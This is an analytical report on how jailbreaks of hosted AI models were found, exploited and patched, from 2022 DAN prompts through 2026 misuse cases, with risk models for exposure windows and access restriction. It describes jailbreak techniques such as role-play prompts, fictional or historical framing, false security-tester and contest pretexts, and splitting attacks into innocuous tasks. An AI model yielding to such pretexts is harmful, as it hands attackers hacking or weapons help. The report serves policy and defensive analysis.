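In a 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues studied filters that have less computing power than the models they protect, which is how developers usually build them to keep costs down. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, they proved that some models will answer harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. A prompt can contain a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. They conclude that a developer can't make a model safe with filters that check only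 its inputs and outputs.

Both proofs are about perfect filters, and a developer can avoid some of the difficulty by accepting mistakes. A filter that can't decode a message can block it. This will also block some harmless coded messages, but few ordinary users send those. The result about weaker filters also shows only that vulnerable models exist, and it applies to filters outside the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now both check the model's internal computations as it writes, so the filter can reuse some of the model's work. Their systems therefore don't meet the exact conditions of the proof, though they may still be vulnerable.

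Like Vassilev's proof, these results don't establish how long it takes, on average, to find a jailbreak. In principle, anyone can open an encrypted file by guessing the key, but people still rely on encryption because guessing would take far too long. Cryptographers can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try, but AI developers have no similar calculation for jailbreaks. They only have records of how long particular people took with particular tools, and a better search method can quickly make those records out of date.

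## How past jailbreaks were discovered and patched

Red-team tests measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. A developer that relies on patching also has to learn of each jailbreak early and fix it before many people use it. Evidence on how well developers do this comes mostly from models already in public use. Most of these cases are poorly documented, because developers rarely publish the date of a patch and often can't know when an attacker first used a technique.

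### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, users began sharing prompts that told it to play DAN ("do anything now"), a character with no rules to follow. CNAS counts DAN as a universal jailbreak because the same text worked with almost any forbidden request.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The 1,405 jailbreaks among them came from 803 accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

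The researchers picked 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. GPT-3.5, then the standard model in ChatGPT, answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity when asked directly. It answered 52% on average when they added a jailbreak, and 100% with the most effective one. Across all 13 areas, five of the jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of those five had been online for over 240 days.

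A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so the researchers also tested the jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the 1 March 2023 version and 67.1% on the 13 June version, but only 10.3% on the 6 November version. The first DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January, so an effective patch for this model took at least five months and perhaps as many as ten.

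OpenAI had not announced a patch, but Shen and colleagues inferred one from the model's behaviour. The November version answered direct questions about as often as before, so OpenAI hadn't simply made it stricter. However, it refused even to add one and one when the prompt included one of the old jailbreaks. The patch apparently recognised the jailbreak text itself, regardless of the request.

This patch was easy to get around, like other blocks on fixed text. Small changes to the wording raised the success rate of the best jailbreak from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, usually within a few attempts. The average success rate recovered less, reaching at most 39%, so the patch kept a good part of its effect. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version without rewording.

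Because most people posted their jailbreaks publicly, OpenAI could collect examples as easily as anyone else. Some Discord users tried to avoid detection by asking others not to post one family of jailbreaks on public platforms, and it circulated on Discord for 142 days before it reached Reddit. Shen and colleagues reported their findings directly to OpenAI and four other organisations, but by the time they submitted their paper, only the group behind the open-weight model Vicuna had acknowledged them.

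### The automatically generated strings of July 2023

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method that automatically generates strings of text that can jailbreak a model when added to the end of a forbidden request. Shen and colleagues note that the method needs access to a model's internal parameters, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. But strings generated on those models often worked on hosted ones too.

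Companies blocked the published strings, on dates that are not known exactly, but newly generated ones still worked. A person had to think of each new version of DAN, whereas a computer could generate new strings faster than a company could block them. Anyone who could run the software could therefore get around the blocks, which only stopped people who copied strings from the paper.

### Time Bandit

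Dave Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak known as Time Bandit in November 2024. He found that he could get ChatGPT-4o to answer questions it should have refused by first confusing it about the historical period in which a conversation was set. SC Media reports that he tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly, and heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that the company referred him to an outside platform for bug reports.

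Kuszmar eventually reported the problem through CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws between researchers and companies. According to its notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. It published the notice 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, and by then listed the problem as mitigated.

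When CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt with a warning that it violated the rules, then answered it anyway, so one safeguard had detected the attack without stopping the answer. CERT/CC doesn't say whether this happened before or after OpenAI's repair. OpenAI's statement doesn't describe the repair, and the notice contains no test of it, so outsiders can't tell from the notice whether OpenAI blocked some typical phrasings or dealt with the whole technique.

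In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described a jailbreak that asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario. The same wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other services. Shen and colleagues had already found a family of jailbreaks in 2023 that set their requests in an invented world, and the Time Bandit jailbreak used a historical setting in a similar way. Companies may well have blocked many specific versions in those two years, but none of these developers had blocked the general approach.

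### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The people behind these jailbreaks mostly wanted to share or publish them, but in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using one to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

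The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

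According to Anthropic, the operators were detected because they kept the attack going for so long. At its peak, their software sent several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. A smaller or slower operation with the same cover story might have gone undetected for longer.

Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for part of that time. The company also warned affected organisations, contacted the authorities and improved its classifiers for detecting hacking. It published the case in November, but reported no test of whether the same cover story would still work. Nearly all the details come from Anthropic, which did not name the victims.

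### Other attackers in 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) disclosed a similar deception that month. An attacker asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, where people legally hack systems built for the purpose, and Gemini helped. Google observed the attacker using this pretext for several weeks. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the attacker was linked to China and that, under the same pretext, Gemini also helped with phishing and with tools for controlling hacked web servers.

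Google says it responds to misuse with classifiers, protections within the model and account bans. By May 2026, however, Google Cloud had described a group that had Gemini act as a senior security auditor. This cover story gives a legitimate reason for hacking, and a classifier cannot check whether it is true.

The attackers in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) spoke Russian and seemed to belong to criminal groups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that when ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, they asked for code step by step and assembled malware from it. OpenAI banned the accounts, which it linked to the groups partly through evidence the users had posted on Telegram.

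The largest set of recent cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the 2025 espionage campaign's method of having AI agents do most of an attack. Claude was therefore still helping attackers with large parts of their operations months after Anthropic improved its classifiers, though this doesn't prove that the improved classifiers had failed against the original cover story.

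In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for weapons development. It doesn't say how long the group had been using Claude.

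In another case, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request led investigators to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later used new identities. The operator also changed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse.

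A bird-flu researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services got help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. The safeguards reduced how much the models helped, though they didn't stop the misuse.

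Stolen accounts make attackers harder to identify. A French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 organisations in a month-long campaign that used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, so Anthropic couldn't find them just by looking for suspicious new accounts.

Developers sometimes learn of jailbreaks from outsiders. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. When Claude objected to scoring journalists by their political loyalty, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scores. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants.

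### Reports about Fable 5

In June 2026, others besides Amazon's researchers reported ways past Fable 5's safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated flatly that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* adds that Pliny the Liberator, whose claim Anthropic disputed, said he had used several AI agents together to get material on hacking and chemistry. Pliny also published what he described as the model's hidden instructions, but Anthropic has not confirmed that they are genuine. It is unclear whether the company changed anything in response.

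Since Fable 5 returned in July, outside testers have published results on it and its successors, but nobody seems to have documented both a jailbreak found in everyday public use and the date it was patched.

In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse it reported for these models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The safeguards may have worked well, but attackers may also have chosen older models that gave them less trouble, as the bird-flu researcher did, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

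### The cases compared

The table leaves out the chikungunya and bird-flu cases, in which people mainly evaded Anthropic's access rules. "Unknown" means no public source gives a clear answer.

| Case | Who found it, and how it became known | Time to first patch | What the developer changed, and any test of it | Did variants return? | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" and related prompts, from late 2022 | Users, who posted them online | Five to ten months on GPT-3.5 | Apparently blocked known jailbreak texts; Shen and colleagues tested it | Yes, with small changes in wording | None traced to a particular prompt |
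| Generated strings, July 2023 | Researchers, who published them | Unknown | Blocked the published strings; new strings got through | Yes | None known |
| Time Bandit, November 2024 | Dave Kuszmar, through CERT/CC | Listed as mitigated 45 days after CERT/CC notified OpenAI | Unknown change; no published test | A related technique worked by April 2025 | None known |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Attackers; Anthropic noticed sustained activity | Bans during a ten-day investigation; date of classifier change unknown | Improved classifiers for hacking; no published test | Similar automated attacks continued in 2026 | A handful of intrusions |
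| Contest pretext on Gemini, 2025 | Attackers; Google observed them | Unknown; in use for several weeks | Unknown change; no published test | Similar cover stories in 2026 | Help with phishing and hacking; victims unknown |
| Step-by-step malware requests, 2025 | Attackers; OpenAI investigated them | Unknown | Account bans; no published test | Unknown | Help with malware; victims unknown |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in testing before release | Unknown | Several updates; the institute could not verify the last | The institute found other universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | None known |
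| Amazon's report on Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers, who told Anthropic; officials also learned of it | At most 19 days | A classifier for the technique; Anthropic and CAISI tested it | Unknown | None known |
| Pliny's claim about Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny, who posted it online; Anthropic disputes it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Missile software in Yemen, disclosed September 2026 | Attackers; Anthropic investigated them | Unknown | Account bans and new classifiers; no published test | Unknown | A rocket test that apparently failed |

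Researchers or hobbyists found six of these jailbreaks, and attackers used the other four. Most researchers set out to break a model and publish the result. The attackers in the Google and OpenAI cases were trying to get ordinary work done, and when the model refused, they tried other approaches until it helped. They needed no special knowledge of AI and had no reason to tell anyone what worked.

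This difference matters for the second premise in the argument for patching, that defenders learn of a jailbreak early. The premise held for Amazon's finding, which reached Anthropic promptly, but only partly for Time Bandit, because Kuszmar spent weeks trying to reach the right people. In the four attacker cases, nobody can establish the exposure window, the time from when an attacker first has a jailbreak until it stops working. The best figure is Google's "several weeks", which covers only the period when Google saw the attacker use the pretext.

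The 2023 patches targeted particular texts. Anthropic's classifier for Amazon's technique was broader, and its response to the espionage campaign was broader still, covering hacking in general. But no developer in the table has shown that it blocked a whole class of jailbreaks, and in several cases the public can't tell what the developer changed.

Published tests of whether the patch worked exist for only three of the ten cases. Variants got past the two patches from 2023, while in Anthropic's own tests, its patch for Fable 5 nearly always blocked the reported technique. These results can't be used to estimate how often patches fail, because people are more likely to publish a test when it breaks something, and the two patches that failed were much cruder than a modern classifier. For the attacker cases, the developers say they strengthened their safeguards or banned accounts, but outsiders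 can't verify how well this worked.

### Silent patches and undetected misuse

Developers can patch hosted models without announcing it, so the public record omits an unknown number of patches. OpenAI's 2023 patch is known only because Shen and colleagues had kept hundreds of old jailbreaks and retested some of them. Developers may have fixed many other jailbreaks within hours, before anyone wrote about them, in which case patching works faster than the table suggests.

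Undetected misuse biases the record in the opposite direction. The table includes only attackers who got caught, because a company can't report an operation it never noticed, so it can't show what share of attackers developers catch. The ones they miss may be quieter and more skilful. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody can tell whether that was most of the accounts misused this way or a small fraction.

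The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they make ordinary misuse look more sophisticated than it is. Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's September report connected his targeting software to a model running on an internal network, where no AI company could monitor what he asked it.

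## Harm done before a patch arrives

The sixth premise in the argument for patching is that attackers do only tolerable harm before the patch arrives. Recorded incidents provide little evidence for or against it, because developers rarely know when an attacker first had a jailbreak or what the attacker did with the answers. Analysts can instead estimate the harm from how long attackers have the jailbreak before the patch, how many people use it in that time, and how dangerous each use is.

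### The parts of the exposure window

A developer has to detect a jailbreak, make a patch and verify that the patch works before it can stop attackers from using the jailbreak. If verification fails, the developer has to rework the patch while the attacks continue.

Developers have the most control over how long it takes to make a patch. They can keep engineers on call and the tools for retraining a classifier ready. They have less control over verification. Their own staff can try many variations of a jailbreak within hours, but an independent check depends on outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5.

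Detection depends largely on the attacker. A developer can monitor traffic and pay for reports, but monitoring won't reveal a jailbreak that someone has found and not yet used. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, uses a simple model to explain why an attacker might wait. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, while AI progress adds one unit to the value of misusing a model every *τ* months. If using the jailbreak today is worth one unit, the expected value of using it after *Δ* months is

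2<sup>−*Δ*/*h*</sup> × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*).

This is highest when *Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or when *Δ* = 0 if that number is negative. The post takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements of how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of six months should wait a little over four months, and one whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait 13 months. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

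An attacker may hold a jailbreak in reserve and first use it when models are much more dangerous. Until then it does no harm, but the developer has no misuse to notice. Finding and patching jailbreaks quickly gives attackers less reason to wait. According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though it gives no documented case.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and none of them would have needed a jailbreak to get past those classifiers during that period.

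### An illustrative calculation

Suppose five attackers a day use a jailbreak for three days, and each use has a 0.1% chance of leading to severe harm. These numbers are invented. If the 15 uses are independent, the chance that at least one leads to severe harm is

1 − 0.999<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.5%.

With ten such incidents a year there are 150 uses, and the chance rises to about 14%.

| Case | Uses per incident | Chance of severe harm per incident | Chance over ten incidents |
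|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five attackers a day, three days, 0.1% per use | 15 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Window of one day | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| One attacker a day | 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% per use | 15 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| All three improvements | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Window of 19 days | 95 | 9.1% | 61% |

The last row uses the longest time Anthropic could have taken to patch Fable 5 in June, though the model was offline for most of that period.

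As long as the chances of harm are small, they depend almost entirely on the number of uses multiplied by the danger of each. Halving the window therefore helps about as much as halving the number of attackers. But a faster patch shortens only the part of the window after the developer notices the jailbreak. If noticing it takes two of the three days, even an instant patch reduces the yearly chance only from 14% to 9.5%.

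Restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can reach the model. It may not reduce harm in proportion, because attackers who pass vetting under a false identity are probably more capable than those whom vetting stops.

The calculation also assumes a constant number of attackers, but a jailbreak posted online will spread. If 5 people use it on the first day, 10 on the second and 20 on the third, more than half of all uses happen on the third day. Patching a public jailbreak one day sooner is then worth much more than the table suggests.

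Whether 14% is tolerable depends on the harm. The expected number of severe events is 0.15 a year. If each one costs a company $10 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. If each one is an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected loss is 150,000 lives a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk-management standards use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do, which do not determine how much risk is tolerable.

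### Biology and computer security

A patch stops a model from giving attackers more answers, but they keep the ones they already have. This matters little if the answer was an abusive message, which can hurt its recipient but does limited damage, or a fraud attempt that a bank blocked. It matters more if the answer was a weapon recipe or a working exploit, which the attacker still has after the patch.

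Someone with instructions for making a biological weapon still has a lot of work to do. Anthropic expects people seeking such weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. They also need practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work involved in making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people succeeded that AI access could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it more than two and a half times. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 63% of those without it.

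AI seems to help more with work that doesn't require a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI help matched or beat experts on some written and computer-based tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes this kind of knowledge from tacit skill, which usually takes years of practice to acquire. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish how much a novice would gain from a jailbroken Fable 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it already said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

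In hacking, a model can write and test the exploit, which leaves fewer steps to the attacker. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits from them without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer. Three days could be plenty of time for a hacker with access to such a model to build an exploit.

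Defenders can make an exploit useless by fixing the flaw it relies on, and they can restore damaged systems from backups, although they can't get stolen data back. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it starts to spread, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a software update.

Defenders often install fixes too late. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may now have only hours to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

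A quick patch is therefore more likely to arrive in time in biology, where it could stop an attacker partway through a long project. But the harm is so great and so hard to reverse that the developer has to succeed almost every time. In computer security, attackers will often have what they need before the patch arrives, so the argument for leaving the model online has to be that the damage is smaller and partly repairable.

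### How a safety case estimates the risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI developer. The paper considers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

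Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays red-teamers to get answers to them and records how long each red-teamer takes to get any given number of answers. Whenever it would have banned a red-teamer, it adds time to their score and lets them keep their account. A separate team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to measure how much time to add.

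These times go into an estimate of the yearly harm:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The model's uplift is *R* with the model available minus *R* without it.

Safeguards reduce the risk in this estimate by making attackers spend more time. If an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and works through *Q* a day, the project takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

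*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 60 answers, an attacker can get three a day, and 5% of those who get all 60 succeed. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, which half of all attackers are willing to spend, so 2.5% of attempts succeed. If safeguards add 40 days and only one attacker in ten will persist for 60 days, the success rate falls to 0.5%. It falls because most attackers give up, not because the safeguards make success impossible for anyone.

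The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also commits to reducing the risk within a month if tests predict that the risk will exceed a set limit, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard and that nobody can patch. The risk rose quickly once the jailbreak appeared, but took three months to exceed the limit.

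This argument supports keeping a model online while the developer works on a patch, as long as attackers would need months to cause the harm. A developer can use it to justify general release only if it is willing to restrict access when a patch fails.

The developer can measure red-team effort but has to rely on expert judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' persistence. Clymer and colleagues call their estimate a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to base such estimates on historical frequencies and case studies, which experts then review. This method should work better for common cybercrimes than for biological attacks by novices, which have few precedents.

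Some of the simulation's assumptions are also doubtful. It holds the number of attempts constant after the jailbreak appears, although a well-publicised jailbreak might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Experts also have to guess how much stolen accounts weaken bans, because red-teamers can't legally use them. The activist who hacked at least 14 organisations through Claude did so with stolen access keys.

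Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice gains little from more than three answers a day. An attacker who expects a patch could instead ask all their questions on the first day and save the answers. The saved answers would not cover problems that come up later, such as the failed rocket test that sent the group in Yemen back to Claude. Still, they could make a short period before a patch much more useful to the attacker than it is in the simulation.

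The method works badly for harms that take only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question. These limits exclude much hacking and any attacker with a state's money and expertise.

### When weaker models can do the same

Even a long delay before a patch does little damage if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that attackers will try several other models if one refuses. Developers therefore often assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it.

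Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would have a severity of zero under Anthropic's draft scheme, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The company reasoned similarly in June, when it argued that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

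This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because taking a model offline doesn't protect anyone from an attack that a freely available model can carry out equally well. But developers may apply it too readily. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Some frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths. The developer would also need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which is hard to determine even for its own model. Williams and colleagues add that an attacker may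 be able to do more with two models together than with either alone.

The baseline also keeps rising. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

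If every developer compares its model with the latest ones, each release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% a month. Together they would raise it by about 10% a month, which would roughly triple it over a year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing their model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

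A fixed baseline would reveal the growth, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that using one could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A developer can report both figures, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi welcomed that choice.

The lag between closed and open models also means that a jailbreak matters most soon after a model's release. If the model is far ahead in hacking, attackers can't download anything equally capable for several months, so a jailbreak that unlocks its full abilities helps them substantially. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws. A year later, the same jailbreak may give attackers little that is new, which makes the argument for leaving the model online much stronger.

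### Copies with no closing date

The exposure window for an open-weight model never closes, because the developer doesn't control the copies people have downloaded. Users can remove the model's trained refusals. When the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused only a few hacking tasks, and repeating those requests was enough to get it to comply. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool to test how well open-weight models resist tampering. One of them says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe.

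In the calculation above, five uses a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm, would lead to an 84% chance of severe harm within a year. The danger of each use for hacking should fall over time as defenders fix the flaws an old model can find. A model that could really help a novice make a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer, because people can't update their immune systems the way they update software.

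Developers can't patch stolen weights either, so thieves can misuse them indefinitely. A thief who steals from a leading developer also doesn't have to wait months for open models to catch up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers commit to protecting their weights against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous. At first, a stolen model probably reaches far fewer people than a published one, but those people are likely to be unusually capable. If they publish the weights, anyone can keep a copy.

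## The case for restricting access

A developer that can't count on patching a jailbreak in time can instead limit who can try one. Supporters argue that some models would give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, and that current safeguards can't reliably keep those abilities from the public. They also think vetting can separate most defenders from most attackers. If so, the developer can give defenders access first, giving them time to repair their systems while it improves its safeguards. Because some possible harms are irreversible and a developer can widen access later, supporters would rather start with too little access than too much.

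The claims depend on each other. A developer with reliable safeguards wouldn't need to vet anyone, and if defenders don't use their head start, it only delays the attacks.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it wrote convincing fake news. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, some researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions from May and the full model in November, calling this a staged release. The feared harms never appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere. This could mean that OpenAI had overestimated the danger or that the delay had given people time to prepare.

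Each stage of that release was also permanent, since people could download the model. In 2022, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative he called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it only through an interface. This allows the developer to limit what people do with the model and prevents them from modifying or copying it. Most leading models now work this way, including Fable 5 on general release. The vetting schemes of 2026 go further, because what a user can get from the model depends on who the user is.

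### What attackers would gain

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

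The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that such a model can also turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours, and sometimes minutes, a task that used to take weeks. In one test on the core of Windows, it took 31 minutes, according to Axios.

The obvious objection is that the advantage doesn't last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. OpenAI needed less time. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. Sol was still weaker in some respects. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but didn't build a complete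 exploit on its own.

Supporters can reply that a temporary advantage justifies a temporary restriction, but the developer then has to keep checking whether the advantage still exists. A restriction that made sense in April could be pointless by autumn if attackers can download a model just as good by then.

### Whether the safeguards are ready

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level abilities would require highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5. Critics can fairly object that a company that judges its own safeguards can declare them ready whenever it wants to sell the model.

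Anthropic has a partial answer. The June announcement called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise. They blocked a lot of legitimate security work so that the model could be sold for other uses. A developer without a precise classifier can often use a crude one instead, as long as it withstands attack.

The claim that safeguards aren't ready is much better supported for hacking than for biology, though a failure in biology could be far worse. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6, while red-teamers rarely got past Anthropic's newest classifiers for biological and chemical weapons.

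### Telling defenders from attackers

Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they intend. A respectable security firm can employ a dishonest tester, and a foreign intelligence service can set up a company with genuine paperwork. Influence may also affect who gets access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

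Imperfect vetting can still help. It reduces the number of people who can try jailbreaks and ties each request to a name, which gives investigators a lead. Most criminals would probably use a weaker model rather than send a company their passport. State-backed groups may be more willing to set up a false identity, so vetting is likely to stop less capable attackers first.

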